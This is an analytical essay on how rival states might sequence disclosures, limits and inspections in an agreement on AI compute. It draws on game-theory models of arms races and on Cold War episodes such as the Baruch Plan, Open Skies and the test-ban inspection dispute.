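Baliga and Sjöström rule out both of these explanations by assuming that inspectors never make mistakes and cost almost nothing. In their model, a small power, B, can try to acquire advanced weapons, and a big power, A, must decide whether to attack B. Inspectors can establish whether B has weapons, but not whether B is the rare kind of state that might pass them to terrorists.

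An unarmed B refuses inspection because some leaders of A would attack if they knew that B was defenceless. Baliga and Sjöström call these leaders opportunists, to distinguish them from hawks, who would attack anyway, and doves, who would not attack a defenceless B. An armed B may also refuse, because if A expects armed states to keep quiet, it may assume that a B that shows its weapons is the dangerous type and attack. When armed and unarmed states both refuse, A learns little from a refusal about whether B has weapons, so the opportunists hesitate.

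Compulsory inspection would remove that hesitation, but B would respond by arming. Suppose B loses 10 if attacked, or 5 if it has weapons. A programme to acquire them costs 1 and succeeds half the time. There is a 10% chance that A's leader is a hawk, a 50% chance of an opportunist and a 40% chance of a dove. If A can see what B has, an unarmed B faces a 60% chance of attack and expects to lose 6, while an armed B faces a 10% chance and expects to lose 0.5. Weapons are therefore worth 5.5 to B, and a 50% chance of getting them is worth 2.75, which is more than the programme costs.

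If A cannot see what B has, B's weapons no longer affect the chance of an attack and only reduce the damage if one comes. The programme is therefore worth its cost only if the chance of an attack exceeds 40%. B cannot always go without weapons, because the opportunists would work this out and attack. But in equilibrium (where neither side wants to change its choices), an ordinary B arms less often than it would under full disclosure.

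Uncertainty about whether B is armed can leave A better off too, whatever kind of leader A has, but only if the cost of weapons falls within a certain range. If weapons are expensive enough, B will not build them even under inspection, so A gains nothing from the uncertainty. If they are cheap, B will probably build them anyway, and an opportunist leading A would rather know whether it has. Uncertainty also leads some opportunists to make the mistake of attacking a B that turns out to be armed. Saddam Hussein relied on such uncertainty in the years before 2003. He told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but refused to remove all doubt because he thought doing so would encourage his enemies to attack.

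The danger in a staged agreement is a buildup before the first declaration. If B expects its list to show a weakness that A could exploit, B has reason to build as fast as it can until the list is due. A long gap between signing and disclosure increases the danger by giving B more time to build.

### Concessions that add to a rival's power

The disclosures discussed so far change only what the rival believes. A disclosure can also make the rival stronger, and a stronger rival can demand more. Fearon (1996), in *Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power*, models this with territory. In each period, one state proposes a division of the land, and the other accepts it or goes to war. The land each state held in the previous period determines its chance of winning.

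Suppose a state's chance of winning a war equals its share of the land. Both states start with half, the discount factor is 0.9, and fighting a war would harm the responding state by as much as one year's control of all the land would benefit it. The proposer demands an extra 1% of the land in every period. The responder concedes each time because so small a loss is never worth a war, and after 50 periods it has no land left. If land had no effect on power, the proposer would take 10% at once and could never get more. When land does affect power, the responder resists large demands more firmly because they would strengthen its rival, but it eventually loses far more.

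How much land the proposer eventually gains depends on how strongly land affects the chance of victory. If each extra 1% of land adds only half a percentage point to that chance, each concession is smaller than the last and the proposer ends up with 70% of the land. If it adds two points, a proposer that starts with half the land ends up with all of it. International relations scholars call the first case defence dominance and the second offence dominance.

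In Fearon's model, these slow losses happen without a war as long as the states can divide the land finely and power changes smoothly. War becomes possible if a small concession, such as the far bank of a river or a commanding height, would produce a jump in power. The stronger state would like to promise not to exploit the jump, but the weaker state has no reason to believe it and may prefer to fight while it still can.

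A and B could exchange their lists of data centres a few entries at a time. A training method is harder to divide, because half of it may be useless to B without the rest. If disclosing the method would let B catch up, A has reason to refuse even if it would gladly reveal everything else. Splitting a concession into small pieces, as Schelling suggested, also offers less protection when each piece helps the rival demand the next.

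### What rivals in a race do with the knowledge

A rival that has learned about the other side's capability can change how fast it races and how much risk it takes, even before the next round of talks. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams that compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, then causes a disaster with a probability of one minus its safety level. A team gets 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − η if a rival wins safely, where η measures the enmity between them.

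The table applies the model to two teams, each with a capability equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2. Enmity is at its maximum of 1, so each team considers its rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

| What each team knows | Safety it chooses | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Neither capability | 1, the maximum | 0% |
| Its own capability | Half its own capability | 33% |
| Both capabilities | The leader's safety equals its lead, up to 1; the other team chooses 0 | 42% |

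A team that knows only its own capability takes risks when it is weak, so the danger comes mainly from races between two weak teams. When both capabilities are public, the leader can use its whole lead for safety and still win, but a small lead leaves it almost no room for precautions.

The abstract of *Racing to the precipice* presents as surprising the finding that the risk of disaster rises as the teams know more. But whether public capabilities are more dangerous than private ones depends on the level of enmity and the range of capabilities. If enmity is 0.5 and capabilities range only from 0 to 1, the chance of disaster is 56% when each team knows only its own capability and 42% when both are public.

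Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. Their two states choose safety in the same way, but luck also affects who wins, and a parameter m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 in the final score gives a state a 62% chance of winning when m is 5 and a 99% chance when m is 50. As m grows without limit, the model becomes that of Armstrong and colleagues.

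The value of knowing a rival's capability depends on decisiveness, m. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, with high enmity, public knowledge is more dangerous than private knowledge when m is above about 6 and safer when it is below. When capabilities are public, some pairs of states learn that they are far apart and compete less, while others learn that they are close and cut safety to get ahead. When m is low, luck matters more and cutting safety adds little to a state's chance of winning, so even close rivals are reluctant to do it. A state that knows neither capability is never more dangerous, on average, than one that knows its own, but this case is unrealistic because governments know something about their own programmes.

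Enmity lowers safety in every version of the model. Letting the eventual loser run risky tests also lowers safety, because each state then bears the risk of its rival's carelessness and benefits less from its own caution.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of private knowledge with the missile race of the 1950s. In 1957 Nikita Khrushchev boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States hurried to catch up. By 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4, and by 1965 it had more than 1,000. A truthful Soviet disclosure might have prevented some of this buildup. According to the unravelling argument, the lack of proof should have made the Americans doubt Khrushchev's claim, but they feared that the Soviet Union was strong.

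Emery-Xu and colleagues use Sputnik as their example of the opposite danger. The United States learned from the Soviet launch in October 1957 that its rival was ahead but close enough to catch, and it launched its own satellite four months later. These cases show that the mechanisms are plausible, but they do not test the model, because the researchers picked them to illustrate it. A satellite race also carried much less risk of a global disaster than the races in the model.

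Neither model includes an agreement or lets the states choose what to disclose, and what each state knows is set at the start. The results therefore describe the effect a disclosure would have if the agreement later collapsed and the race resumed. A and B need to know this effect before they exchange lists, because it determines part of each side's exit value.

### A leader or a follower that goes first

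If A leads by more than B thinks, A has good reason to disclose how capable its systems are. B then learns that cutting safety is unlikely to win it the race. A can be more cautious, and its bargaining position improves. The main drawback is the ratchet effect, since B can now ask for deeper cuts. A should be much slower to disclose its methods. In Gan's calibration, 81% of the follower's initial progress comes from knowledge that spreads from the leader. Anything that speeds up this spread brings the two closer to equality, and public knowledge of capabilities is most dangerous when they are nearly equal. Stafford, Trager and Dafoe (2022), in *Safety Not Guaranteed*, find that when rivals are only moderately hostile, or the follower is not very capable, the follower does not use a risky technology unless it catches up. Helping it catch up could remove that restraint.

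If A's lead is smaller than B thinks, A would rather not disclose it. Disclosure would weaken A's bargaining position and might prompt B to race to catch up. But if leaders with large leads usually disclose them, B will infer from A's silence that A's lead is small.

B, the follower, faces the worst choice when it is far behind. Showing how far behind it is could calm A and make the race safer for everyone. But B would lose any protection it gets from A's uncertainty, and A could then insist on harsher terms. B should therefore want guarantees about the later limits before it discloses anything. If B is closer than A believes, disclosure would improve its terms, but late in a decisive race it could also frighten A into cutting safety. Both risks are smaller while progress is still uncertain, which is a reason to exchange information about capabilities early in the race.

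The two sides can weaken the ratchet effect by agreeing on the limits before they see each other's lists. If each side may keep 60% of the chips it declares, both have reason to exaggerate, because a side that declares more can keep more. A fixed number that is the same for both sides removes this incentive, since neither can raise its limit by misreporting its stock. But a number chosen before the lists are exchanged may turn out to require one side to give up most of its chips and the other almost none. The side that has to give up more will then want to reopen the terms, and both sides will know this when they write their lists.

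## Proof of compliance, exposure of secrets, and three possible orders

Even if A and B agree on the limits before they see each other's lists, each still has to let the other check that it is complying, which brings back the trade-off between transparency and security. Coe and Vaynman model how much checking two rivals can accept. In their model, a state is either open or closed in each period and does not reveal itself in stages. The model therefore gives conditions that every stage of an agreement has to meet, but does not show which stage should come first.

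### How much openness a deal needs, and how much it can survive

Two states, A and B, bargain over benefits that both want. B can arm, and A can monitor B. (Coe and Vaynman find similar results when both sides can arm.) In each period, A either offers B a share of the benefits or takes a costly action against B, such as a war or an arms buildup, which ends the game. If A makes an offer, B decides whether to open itself to monitoring and whether to accept. A rejection also leads to conflict. After accepting, B can secretly invest in new arms. The investment usually fails, but if it succeeds, A learns of it at once. If it fails, A may still detect the attempt, and is more likely to do so when B is open. A never detects an attempt that B did not make.

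Openness can also reveal things that would help A and harm B in a conflict. Without a deal, B therefore keeps A's inspectors out, even though both sides know that B is arming. As Coe and Vaynman point out in their appendix, B does this to protect its position in a conflict, not to hide its arms programme.

Under a deal, A offers B better terms as long as it detects no arming, so A needs a good enough chance of catching B. Suppose that a deal saves the two sides 2 in total compared with a conflict. An attempt to arm costs B 0.1 and has a 10% chance of success, and success would leave B 12 better off than a conflict would. The attempt is then worth 1.1 to B, before counting what B might lose by it. B can lose at most 2, because A will not reward it with more than the deal saves. It loses this reward if the attempt succeeds, since A then sees the new arms, or if A detects a failed attempt. The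 combined chance of these must be at least 55%, which means that A has to detect half of all failed attempts. In general, if one ignores discounting over a single period, the condition is

[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ λG − k

where λ is the chance that an attempt succeeds, τ the chance that A detects a failed one, S the saving from the deal, G B's gain from success and k the cost of trying. Coe and Vaynman call this the transparency requirement.

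The security requirement limits how much inspections can improve A's prospects in a conflict. B can always expel the inspectors and arm in the open, which would give it 1.1 more than an immediate conflict. The deal must therefore give B at least 1.1 of the 2 that it saves, which leaves at most 0.9 for A. If inspections improve A's prospects in a conflict by more than 0.9, A does better by attacking than by keeping the deal. B can foresee this and will not let the inspectors in.

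The table shows two versions of the example. In both, A detects nothing without inspections, its military advantage grows in proportion to the detection rate, and B loses whatever A gains in a conflict.

| What A would gain in a conflict if B were completely open | Detection needed to deter B | Detection B can safely allow |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | At least 53% | Up to 90% |
| 2 | At least 56% | Up to 45% |

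The required rate is slightly above 50% because better prospects in a conflict entitle A to more of the deal's benefits, which leaves less to reward B. If complete openness is worth 1 to A, any detection rate from 53% to 90% will support a deal. If it is worth 2, no detection rate will support one, even though both states would prefer a deal to a conflict.

In the model, if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, the two states could always reach a deal, however tempting it was for B to cheat and however slowly A could respond. With perfect detection, cheating leaves B in the same position as arming without a deal, because A sees B arming and responds just as slowly in both cases. Signing therefore does not weaken A militarily, and both sides save money while the deal lasts. So the fear of cheating cannot by itself explain why arms control is rare. This result assumes that B could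 open up enough for A to be sure of detecting a violation, which is probably possible for a shipyard but harder for a computation that could run in any of a thousand buildings.

The trade-off between transparency and security is worse when the forbidden activity is small, quick or easy to disguise, and when it takes place near other secrets. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing fissile material, the uranium or plutonium in a nuclear weapon, with a ban on turning the material into weapons. Production needs a few large plants that work slowly. Weapons could be assembled at any of a large number of military bases, where the tests look like ordinary work with explosives, so inspectors would need access to all of them. The trade-off is milder for a country with a free press and civilian-owned plants, because its rivals already know much of what inspectors would see.

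### Warships without inspectors, aircraft without limits

Coe and Vaynman looked for the trade-off in the interwar years, the Cold War, and the dispute over Iraq's weapons before 2003. The interwar years allow the cleanest comparison because the same governments limited one kind of weapon but failed to limit others.

The naval treaties signed in Washington in 1922 and London in 1930 capped the size and number of large warships without providing for inspections. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, and spies and newspapers could follow the work. The British Admiralty thought inspectors were unnecessary because there could be "no real doubt as to the facts". Small excesses in tonnage might escape notice, but they hardly mattered.

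Aircraft and armies were harder to watch. A factory that made civilian planes could soon make bombers, and a country with conscription could expand its army quickly. Inspectors could have checked limits on both, as Allied teams had shown in Germany after the First World War, and France insisted on inspections as part of any deal. Britain refused. Its stocks of war material had fallen to a level that the Admiralty considered safe only while other countries did not know about it. British ministers worried about what France would see, as well as enemies, since France was relying on a British promise to defend it against Germany. The United States feared that Japanese inspectors would learn too much about its defences in the Philippines.

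These records show that officials saw the trade-off and used it in their arguments. They are weaker evidence that the trade-off decided the outcome, because an official who disliked a treaty for other reasons could always object that inspections would expose secrets. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opposition depends on the trade-off too, since hawks would have less to complain about if a state could safely accept strict inspections. They also calculate that the arms races in their three settings account for almost 40% of the world's military spending over two centuries. The cases were therefore important, but the figure doesn't show how much of that spending a milder trade-off would have prevented.

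States can sometimes avoid the problem by narrowing what inspectors see. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested explosives for weapons. Critics called this a gap, but Coe and Vaynman argue that Iran might have rejected a deal that covered the bases, because visits to them could have given the United States a list of targets. Another option is a third party that inspects everything and reports only whether a state has complied. Both sides then have to trust the third party to report violations and keep out spies, but the United States reportedly used the United Nations inspections in Iraq to gather intelligence.

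### Technologies that are hard to inspect safely

Almost every weapon shares technology with some civilian product, but this does not always prevent an agreement to limit weapons. If outsiders can easily tell military from civilian use, a limit needs little inspection. Inspectors also learn little beyond what they came to check when the technology has few other uses.

| | Few other uses | Many other uses |
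|---|---|---|
| **Military use is easy to recognise** | Long-range missiles in silos: satellites could check the limits | Warships: limits without inspections |
| **Military use is hard to recognise** | Plants that make nuclear fuel: limits with intrusive inspections | Anti-satellite and cyber weapons: hardly any limits |

A plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, so governments could not rely on satellites to check compliance with the 1968 Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most were still willing to admit inspectors, who would learn little about a country's other armed forces. West German officials did worry in 1967 that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets, but their concern was limited to nuclear technology.

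Anti-satellite weapons present both difficulties. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also disable it. To tell which purpose a spacecraft served, inspectors would have needed a close look at machines that armies and businesses also used for many other things. The United States and the Soviet Union failed three times to agree on a ban.

AI probably belongs with anti-satellite weapons. The same chips and often the same model can serve a hospital or a weapons laboratory, and inspectors who looked closely enough to tell the difference could learn a great deal about both. Limits on harmful actions would be easier to check from outside than limits on capabilities, but a rival would learn of a violation only after the harm, which is too late if the harm is a decisive lead. A and B would do better to limit the chips themselves, or other things that inspectors can count without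 seeing what the chips are computing.

### When better sensors make agreement harder

Vaynman's *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) argues that better monitoring technology sometimes makes the problem worse, since a sensor that can find more violations can usually find more secrets too.

Technology clearly helps when it works from outside a country's borders. A satellite takes the same pictures whether or not a treaty exists, so using those pictures to check a limit exposes nothing new. By April 2021, almost 1,000 very small satellites were in orbit, most of them owned by companies and universities. A government can also publish commercial images as evidence of a breach without revealing what its own spy satellites can do.

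Inside the country, the host's acceptance of monitoring depends on whether the monitoring side can prove how much it is collecting, which Vaynman calls demonstrable control. The host can decide where an inspector goes and confiscate the inspector's notes, but it can't find out what the inspector remembers. A fixed camera is safer in this respect, since both sides can agree on where it points and how much detail it records. A drone is worse than either, because it can change course, and its owner would have to reveal how it works to prove that it won't. Old and familiar equipment may therefore be more acceptable to the host than the best equipment available.

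Vaynman expects small satellites to make agreements more likely and AI to make them less likely. AI can search satellite images for missiles much faster than people can. But it also makes a state less sure which facts to hide, because a rival's AI might combine several harmless details into a dangerous one. The rival cannot offer much reassurance without exposing its own AI. A cheat could also use AI to forge images. Part of this assessment rests on how unreliable AI systems were in 2021, and that part is out of date. The worry about harmless details is stronger now, because better systems can infer more from the same inspection.

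### Three orders for the same agreement

Coe and Vaynman's two requirements apply to one period at a time, but in a staged agreement B keeps what it learned in earlier periods. The following example extends the trade-off over time, using numbers invented for this report.

Suppose that staying in the agreement is always worth 10 to each party, however many steps remain. A party that had learned everything about its rival and left before any limits applied would get 15. Limits reduce this, because a party with fewer chips can do less with what it knows. The knowledge is worth 80% as much to a party that has carried out a third of its limits, 60% after two thirds, and 40% after all of them. A party can also cheat by ignoring limits while nobody can check them. Ignoring all of them gets it 12 before the other side finds out and the agreement ends, and ignoring a third gets it 4.

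If A and B disclose everything first, each can then leave with 15, which is more than the 10 it gets by staying. B did this with A's map of data centres. If they carry out all the limits first, neither can check the other, and each gets 12 by cheating. Both orders fail, even though both parties prefer the completed agreement to no agreement.

Now suppose they alternate. In each of three rounds, they disclose a third of their sites and then apply the limits to those sites while inspectors watch.

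| Moment | Share disclosed | Usefulness of the knowledge | Exit value |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the first disclosure | One third | 100% | 5 |
| After the second disclosure | Two thirds | 80% | 8 |
| After the third disclosure | All | 60% | 9 |
| After the last limits | All | 40% | 6 |

The exit value never reaches 10, so neither party wants to leave. Each disclosure gives a party more knowledge it could leave with, but the limits already in force make all of that knowledge less useful, including what the party learned in earlier rounds.

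The inspectors have to be present while the limits take effect. If they arrived months later, a party could ignore the last third of its limits, gain 4, and then leave with knowledge worth 9, for a total of 13. Putting each limit before the matching disclosure in each round would lower an honest party's exit values to 4, 6 and 6, but a party that cheated on the last limit and stayed for the last disclosure would still get 13.

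More valuable secrets call for smaller steps. If complete knowledge is worth 18 instead of 15, the exit value in the third round is 10.8, and the agreement fails. With six rounds, the exit value peaks at 9, and the agreement holds. Smaller steps help because the parties disclose less before the next limit applies, but they help only up to a point. A party that has gone five-sixths of the way has five-sixths of the knowledge at half its original usefulness. If complete knowledge is worth more than 24, the party's exit value at that point is above 10 however small the steps are.

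Alternation works only if limits are slow to undo. If a party that leaves can drop its limits at once, the limits don't reduce the value of what it knows, and the exit values become 5, 10 and 15. A pause in training may be that easy to drop. Lockwood and Thomas found that a little reversibility supports cooperation, since it lets the injured party retaliate. These two points are compatible if a limit can be undone, but slowly enough that the other side can respond before the party that left can make full use of its knowledge.

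Enforcing the last third of the limits requires inspections that continue after the final round. Before the final round, a party that cheats can expect a later check to expose it. Without standing inspections, no check would follow that round, so a party that secretly rebuilt a third of its capacity would gain 4 and keep the 10 as well. Standing inspections deter this only if the other side can take away the 10 when inspectors find a violation.

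### Knowledge that pays only on leaving

Some knowledge is as useful to a party that stays as to one that leaves, although the example assumes that everything a party learns gives it a reason to leave. Suppose A's disclosures teach B a cheaper way to cool its data centres, which saves B 3. B now gets 13 by staying, but its exit value has also risen by 3, so the saving does not affect its choice, however many such disclosures A makes. A may still regret helping a competitor and getting nothing in return.

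A map of A's sites, by contrast, is useful to B only if B leaves, because B cannot attack or sabotage the sites while the agreement lasts. Each new entry on the map adds to the exit value but not to the value of staying, so a hundred disclosures that each seem too minor to matter can together outweigh the 10.

Much of what A and B might reveal lies between these cases. A more efficient training method is useful under a cap, since B can do more with the chips it may keep, but it is worth more if B can use all of its chips. If the method is worth 2 inside the agreement and 7 outside, only the difference of 5 counts as a reason to leave. A looser cap would let B gain more from the method without leaving, but it would also restrict B less.

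Some knowledge loses its value with time, because A can move equipment or change its guards' routines, and a training method may soon become widely known. For such knowledge, a slower schedule would lower the exit value, because the earliest disclosures would be out of date before B received the last. The location of a large data centre does not go out of date in this way.

### Selling and trading secrets piece by piece

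Gradual release also solves a problem in ordinary commerce. A buyer will not pay much for a secret of unknown quality, but once the seller has revealed it, the buyer has no reason to pay. *Selling Information* (Hörner and Skrzypacz, 2016) studies a seller who has neither a patent nor an enforceable contract, and shows when the seller does best to give part of the information away and then sell the rest in small pieces.

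Suppose A offers B a training method with a 25% chance of working. B would gain 1 by building on a good method and lose 1 by building on a bad one. If A sells the whole secret at once, B will pay at most 0.25. Suppose A instead starts with a free test that a good method always passes and a bad one passes a third of the time. If the method passes, B puts the chance that it works at 50% and will pay 0.5 for the rest. If A splits the rest into two further tests and charges B what each is worth to it, the owner of a good method earns 0.59, or 0.69 with very many small tests. That owner collects every payment because the method passes every test, while the owner of a bad method drops out along the way. Both sides continue because B wants the next result and A wants the next payment. A still gets only part of the value, though Hörner and Skrzypacz find that it could get the maximum with the help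 of a third party.

A sale is easier to arrange than a staged agreement, because the buyer has paid in full by the time it knows everything, and the seller does not care what the buyer does next. In a staged agreement, B offers restraint in exchange for A's disclosures, and most of that restraint is still to come when the disclosures are complete. Splitting the disclosures into small pieces ensures that B gives something in return for each one, but only the limits and A's ability to retaliate keep B from using what it has learned.

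*Quid pro quo* (Blume and Park, 2022) comes closer to the position of A and B, since in its model each rival loses if the other learns the truth first. For example, two journalists each want to be the first to name the factory that polluted a river. Each has a list of suspects, and only the guilty factory is on both lists. Revealing a name might give the rival the story, so neither will reveal many at once, but both can gain by taking turns revealing names. They need more rounds when they know less at the start.

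No disclosure can follow in return for the last one, so the party making it needs a separate motive. Suppose that both journalists are down to two names and one of them reveals a name. If it is also on the rival's list, the rival publishes. If the rival stays silent, the first journalist knows that the other name is the guilty one. When a scoop is worth 3 and losing it is worth −1, revealing the name is worth 1 on average, ignoring the delay. A and B have no equivalent, since A would learn very little if B stayed silent after receiving A's last list. They have to rely on the continuing benefits of the agreement.

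Blume and Park add that a binding promise to reciprocate would not remove the need for small steps unless each side also promised not to act on what it learned until both had finished. Limits can partly replace that second promise. The danger of a rising exit value also appears in Compte and Jehiel's work on bargaining, which Blume and Park cite. The parties there move gradually because a large concession would improve the other side's position if it ended the talks.

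People seem to think about such exchanges in much the same way. *Expectations of Reciprocity when Competitors Share Information* (Ganglmair, Holcomb and Myung, 2019) reports a laboratory game in which competitors could take turns sharing information. The most important factor was whether a player believed the other intended to reciprocate.

*Achieving Cooperation under Privacy Concerns* (Dziuda and Gradwohl, 2012) models two possible partners who must each reveal evidence before they can work together. If one turns out to have nothing useful, whatever the other has already revealed is a loss. Taking turns in small steps is best when the early pieces of evidence do little harm to the side revealing them or are likely to expose a useless partner. When the early pieces are harmful to reveal and prove little, it is better for one side to reveal everything first, so that the other risks its secrets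 only with a partner that has proved useful. If the parties can choose the order in which they reveal their evidence, they should start with the pieces that are least valuable or most informative.

For A and B, that suggests starting with the large data centres that the other side has probably already found in satellite images. Confirming these reveals little, and each side can check the other's list against its own images. If B leaves out a site that A has photographed, A learns that B's list is false before A has revealed any site that B did not know about.

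## Inspection first or disarmament first

For most of the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union argued over whether inspection or disarmament should come first. The Americans wanted inspectors at work before they gave up any weapons, and the Soviets wanted weapons destroyed before foreigners saw much of their country. Each government preferred the order that exposed the other. The argument began in 1946, when only the United States had the atomic bomb.

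### The Baruch Plan and Gromyko's reply

In *The Baruch Plan* (1946), a speech to the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission on 14 June, the financier Bernard Baruch proposed an international authority that would own or manage every dangerous atomic activity. One of its first jobs would be to find out how much uranium and thorium existed and where, and to take control of these supplies. The United States would keep its bombs until the whole system was working, including punishments that no great power could veto. The United States would then stop making bombs, dispose of the ones it had and give the authority its know-how.

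Baruch was building on a State Department report from that March. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) proposed releasing American secrets in batches, each when the work required it. A committee under Dean Acheson, the under secretary of state, described four batches in its covering letter. Delegates would get enough theory to judge the plan while they negotiated. The authority would get most of the remaining science once it was set up, the industrial know-how when it was ready to run plants, and the knowledge of how to build the bomb last.

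The committee thought the first batch might save a well-equipped rival as much as a year of a five-year effort. Barnard and colleagues believed nobody could estimate this reliably without knowing the rival's plans. Neither group knew that Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had already passed details of the bomb's design to Soviet intelligence. The first batch would therefore probably have helped the Soviets less than the Americans feared.

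Barnard and colleagues also considered what would happen if the plan collapsed halfway. They concluded that the United States would be in a favourable position throughout the transition because the bomb plants would still be on American soil. This advantage reassured Washington but made the plan unattractive to Moscow. If either country had withdrawn at an early stage, the United States would have kept its bombs, its factories and whatever it had learned from an international survey of Soviet uranium, while the Soviet Union would have gained only some knowledge of physics.

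Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate reversed the order. Gromyko (1946), in *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons*, proposed that all parties destroy their atomic weapons, finished or unfinished, within three months of the treaty's entry into force. The text, which Potyarkin and Kortunov (1986) reprint in *The USSR Proposes Disarmament*, does not provide for inspection. Each state would pass laws to punish violators on its own territory.

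| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko's draft |
|---|---|---|
| **First major step** | Survey and control of uranium and thorium | Destruction of all atomic weapons |
| **What the Soviet Union reveals early** | Its ore deposits and mines, to an international staff | Nothing |
| **What the United States reveals early** | Atomic theory, to the governments in the negotiations, and its own ore | Nothing, unless it chooses to prove the destruction |
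| **American bombs at that point** | Kept | Destroyed |

Under Gromyko's sequence, the Americans would have given up their only atomic advantage without any way to find out whether Soviet laboratories were building a bomb. The laboratories were building one, and the first Soviet test took place in August 1949. The sequence was slightly less one-sided than it looked, because the draft banned weapons and their production but did not mention the reactors and separation plants that made the explosive material. With those plants, the United States could have rebuilt its stock faster than any other country could have built one.

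In June 1947 the Soviet Union added proposals for inspection. An international commission would inspect mines and plants periodically, check their records and stocks, and carry out special inspections when it suspected a violation. But it could only recommend punishment to the Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Baruch had objected to such a veto, warning that a state that seized an atomic plant on its territory might have a bomb within 12 months, which left little time for debate.

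Barnard and colleagues wrote that the sequence and timing of the American concessions might decide whether other nations accepted the plan, but would not affect whether it could work. They made an exception for control of raw materials, which had to come first because everything else depended on it. Separating acceptance from workability makes sense for engineering but is harder to defend for an agreement that no court can enforce. If one party would rather abandon the plan at the second stage, the plan does not work, even if its inspectors could have done their job well.

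A different order probably would not have saved the negotiations. According to Los Alamos National Laboratory, President Truman refused to eliminate American weapons without guarantees that the Soviet Union could not develop its own. The Soviet papers in the Wilson Center's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* show that Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, followed the talks closely but did not necessarily believe that an agreement was possible or even desirable. The two sides also could not take the same step at the same time, because the United States had bombs to give up while the Soviet Union could mainly offer access.

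### Disclosure without limits

In November 1951 the United States, Britain and France proposed that states disclose all their armed forces and weapons in stages, with verification. The Soviet Union rejected the proposal within two weeks. Disclosing in stages offers little protection unless cuts take effect between stages.

President Eisenhower's "Open Skies" proposal included no arms cuts. At the Geneva summit of July 1955, he suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union exchange plans of their military establishments and let each other photograph them from the air. According to a later summary in Time magazine, the proposal covered all military installations, including nuclear ones. Eisenhower hoped to reduce the fear of surprise attack. Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet party leader, dismissed the idea as spying.

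The Soviet Union had much more to lose from the exchange, although the terms were equal. Anyone could buy maps of the United States and read about its bases in the newspapers, whereas secrecy was one of the few advantages the weaker Soviet air force had. The Americans could also get the photographs without showing the Soviets anything in return. U-2 spy planes began flying over the Soviet Union in July 1956, and satellites took over in August 1960.

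In July 1961, Khrushchev told John McCloy, President Kennedy's disarmament adviser and a member of Acheson's committee in 1946, why he objected. The Soviet record of their talk is in the Wilson Center's *Continuation of a Conversation Between N. S. Khrushchev with J. McCloy* (1961). If monitoring came before disarmament, Khrushchev said, it would be nothing but intelligence. He argued that the Americans would see what the Soviet Union had, and that this might prompt them to abandon disarmament.

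The English translation leaves it unclear whether Khrushchev meant that Soviet or American forces would turn out to be smaller than expected. The argument works either way. A state that finds itself behind may want to catch up before it accepts limits, and a state that finds itself ahead may decide that it does not need them. But Khrushchev had particular reason to worry that the United States would find itself ahead, because an inspection would have shown that his boasts about Soviet missiles were false.

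Khrushchev accepted inspection in principle but wanted the monitoring at each stage of disarmament to match the scale of that stage's cuts. Once disarmament was complete and there were no armies left to spy on, inspectors could go anywhere. Until then, he was prepared to admit them to railway junctions, ports and airfields, but not to missile sites as long as the United States kept bases abroad.

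### Inspecting the weapons a state keeps

Two months later the governments agreed on almost everything else. The *Joint Statement of Agreed Principles for Disarmament Negotiations* (Zorin and Stevenson, 1961), sent to the United Nations, lists eight principles that McCloy had negotiated with Valerian Zorin, the Soviet representative. Disarmament would proceed in stages with fixed time limits. The parties would move to the next stage only after they had reviewed the last one, decided that everyone had carried it out, and confirmed that any new inspection arrangements were ready. No state was to gain a military advantage at any stage.

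The Americans had also wanted a clause requiring inspectors to confirm that the forces each state kept did not exceed the agreed levels, as well as watch the destruction of the rest. Zorin accepted the American draft without it. In *Telegram From the Mission to the United Nations*, McCloy and Dean advised the president to drop the clause. They argued that refusing the rest of the draft because of one sentence would look like a pretext, and that the United States could restate its position in a letter to Zorin on the same day, which it did. So the agreed principles left open the question that had divided the two sides since 1946.

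The United Nations' *First Committee, 1195th Meeting* (1961) records the two sides' public debate that November. Zorin said that inspectors should check disarmament but not the weapons a state was still allowed to keep. He complained that the first stage of the American plan would cut each side's forces to 2.1 million while opening all the remaining forces, the atomic industry and nuclear delivery systems to inspection. He called this legalized espionage. Adlai Stevenson, the American ambassador, replied that watching one weapon being destroyed was pointless if two more might be replacing it, and that the Soviet scheme would let states rearm in secret while they disarmed in public.

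Both objections were sound. Suppose each side declares 1,000 missiles and agrees to destroy 100. Inspectors at the destruction site can confirm that 100 missiles are gone, but they can't tell whether 900 remain or 1,100. To find out, they would have to count missiles at the bases, and each side would then learn where the other keeps 90% of its force in return for a 10% cut.

Zorin also worried that the first stage might be the last. The Department of State's *Telegram 5878 to Certain Diplomatic Missions, June 30*, sent during the 1961 talks, reports the Soviet suspicion that the United States wanted isolated measures with control over armaments instead of general disarmament. Zorin asked why the Americans, if they could accept a time limit for each measure, could not add the limits up and accept one for the whole programme. The American plan published that September did not ease these concerns.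 According to the headline of Toth's (1961) report in *Science*, *U.S. Disarmament Plan*, the plan put inspection in the first stage instead of the third.

### Three inspections or seven

In the negotiations over a nuclear test ban, the same dispute became one over the number of inspections. Daley (2026) recounts in *Proving the Negative* that in early 1963 Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year and the United States asked for seven. Instruments could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, so someone would have to visit the site of some suspicious tremors, and every visit was also a chance to spy. Each number was a political judgment about how much doubt a government could accept, and Daley points out that no technical expert had produced either one.

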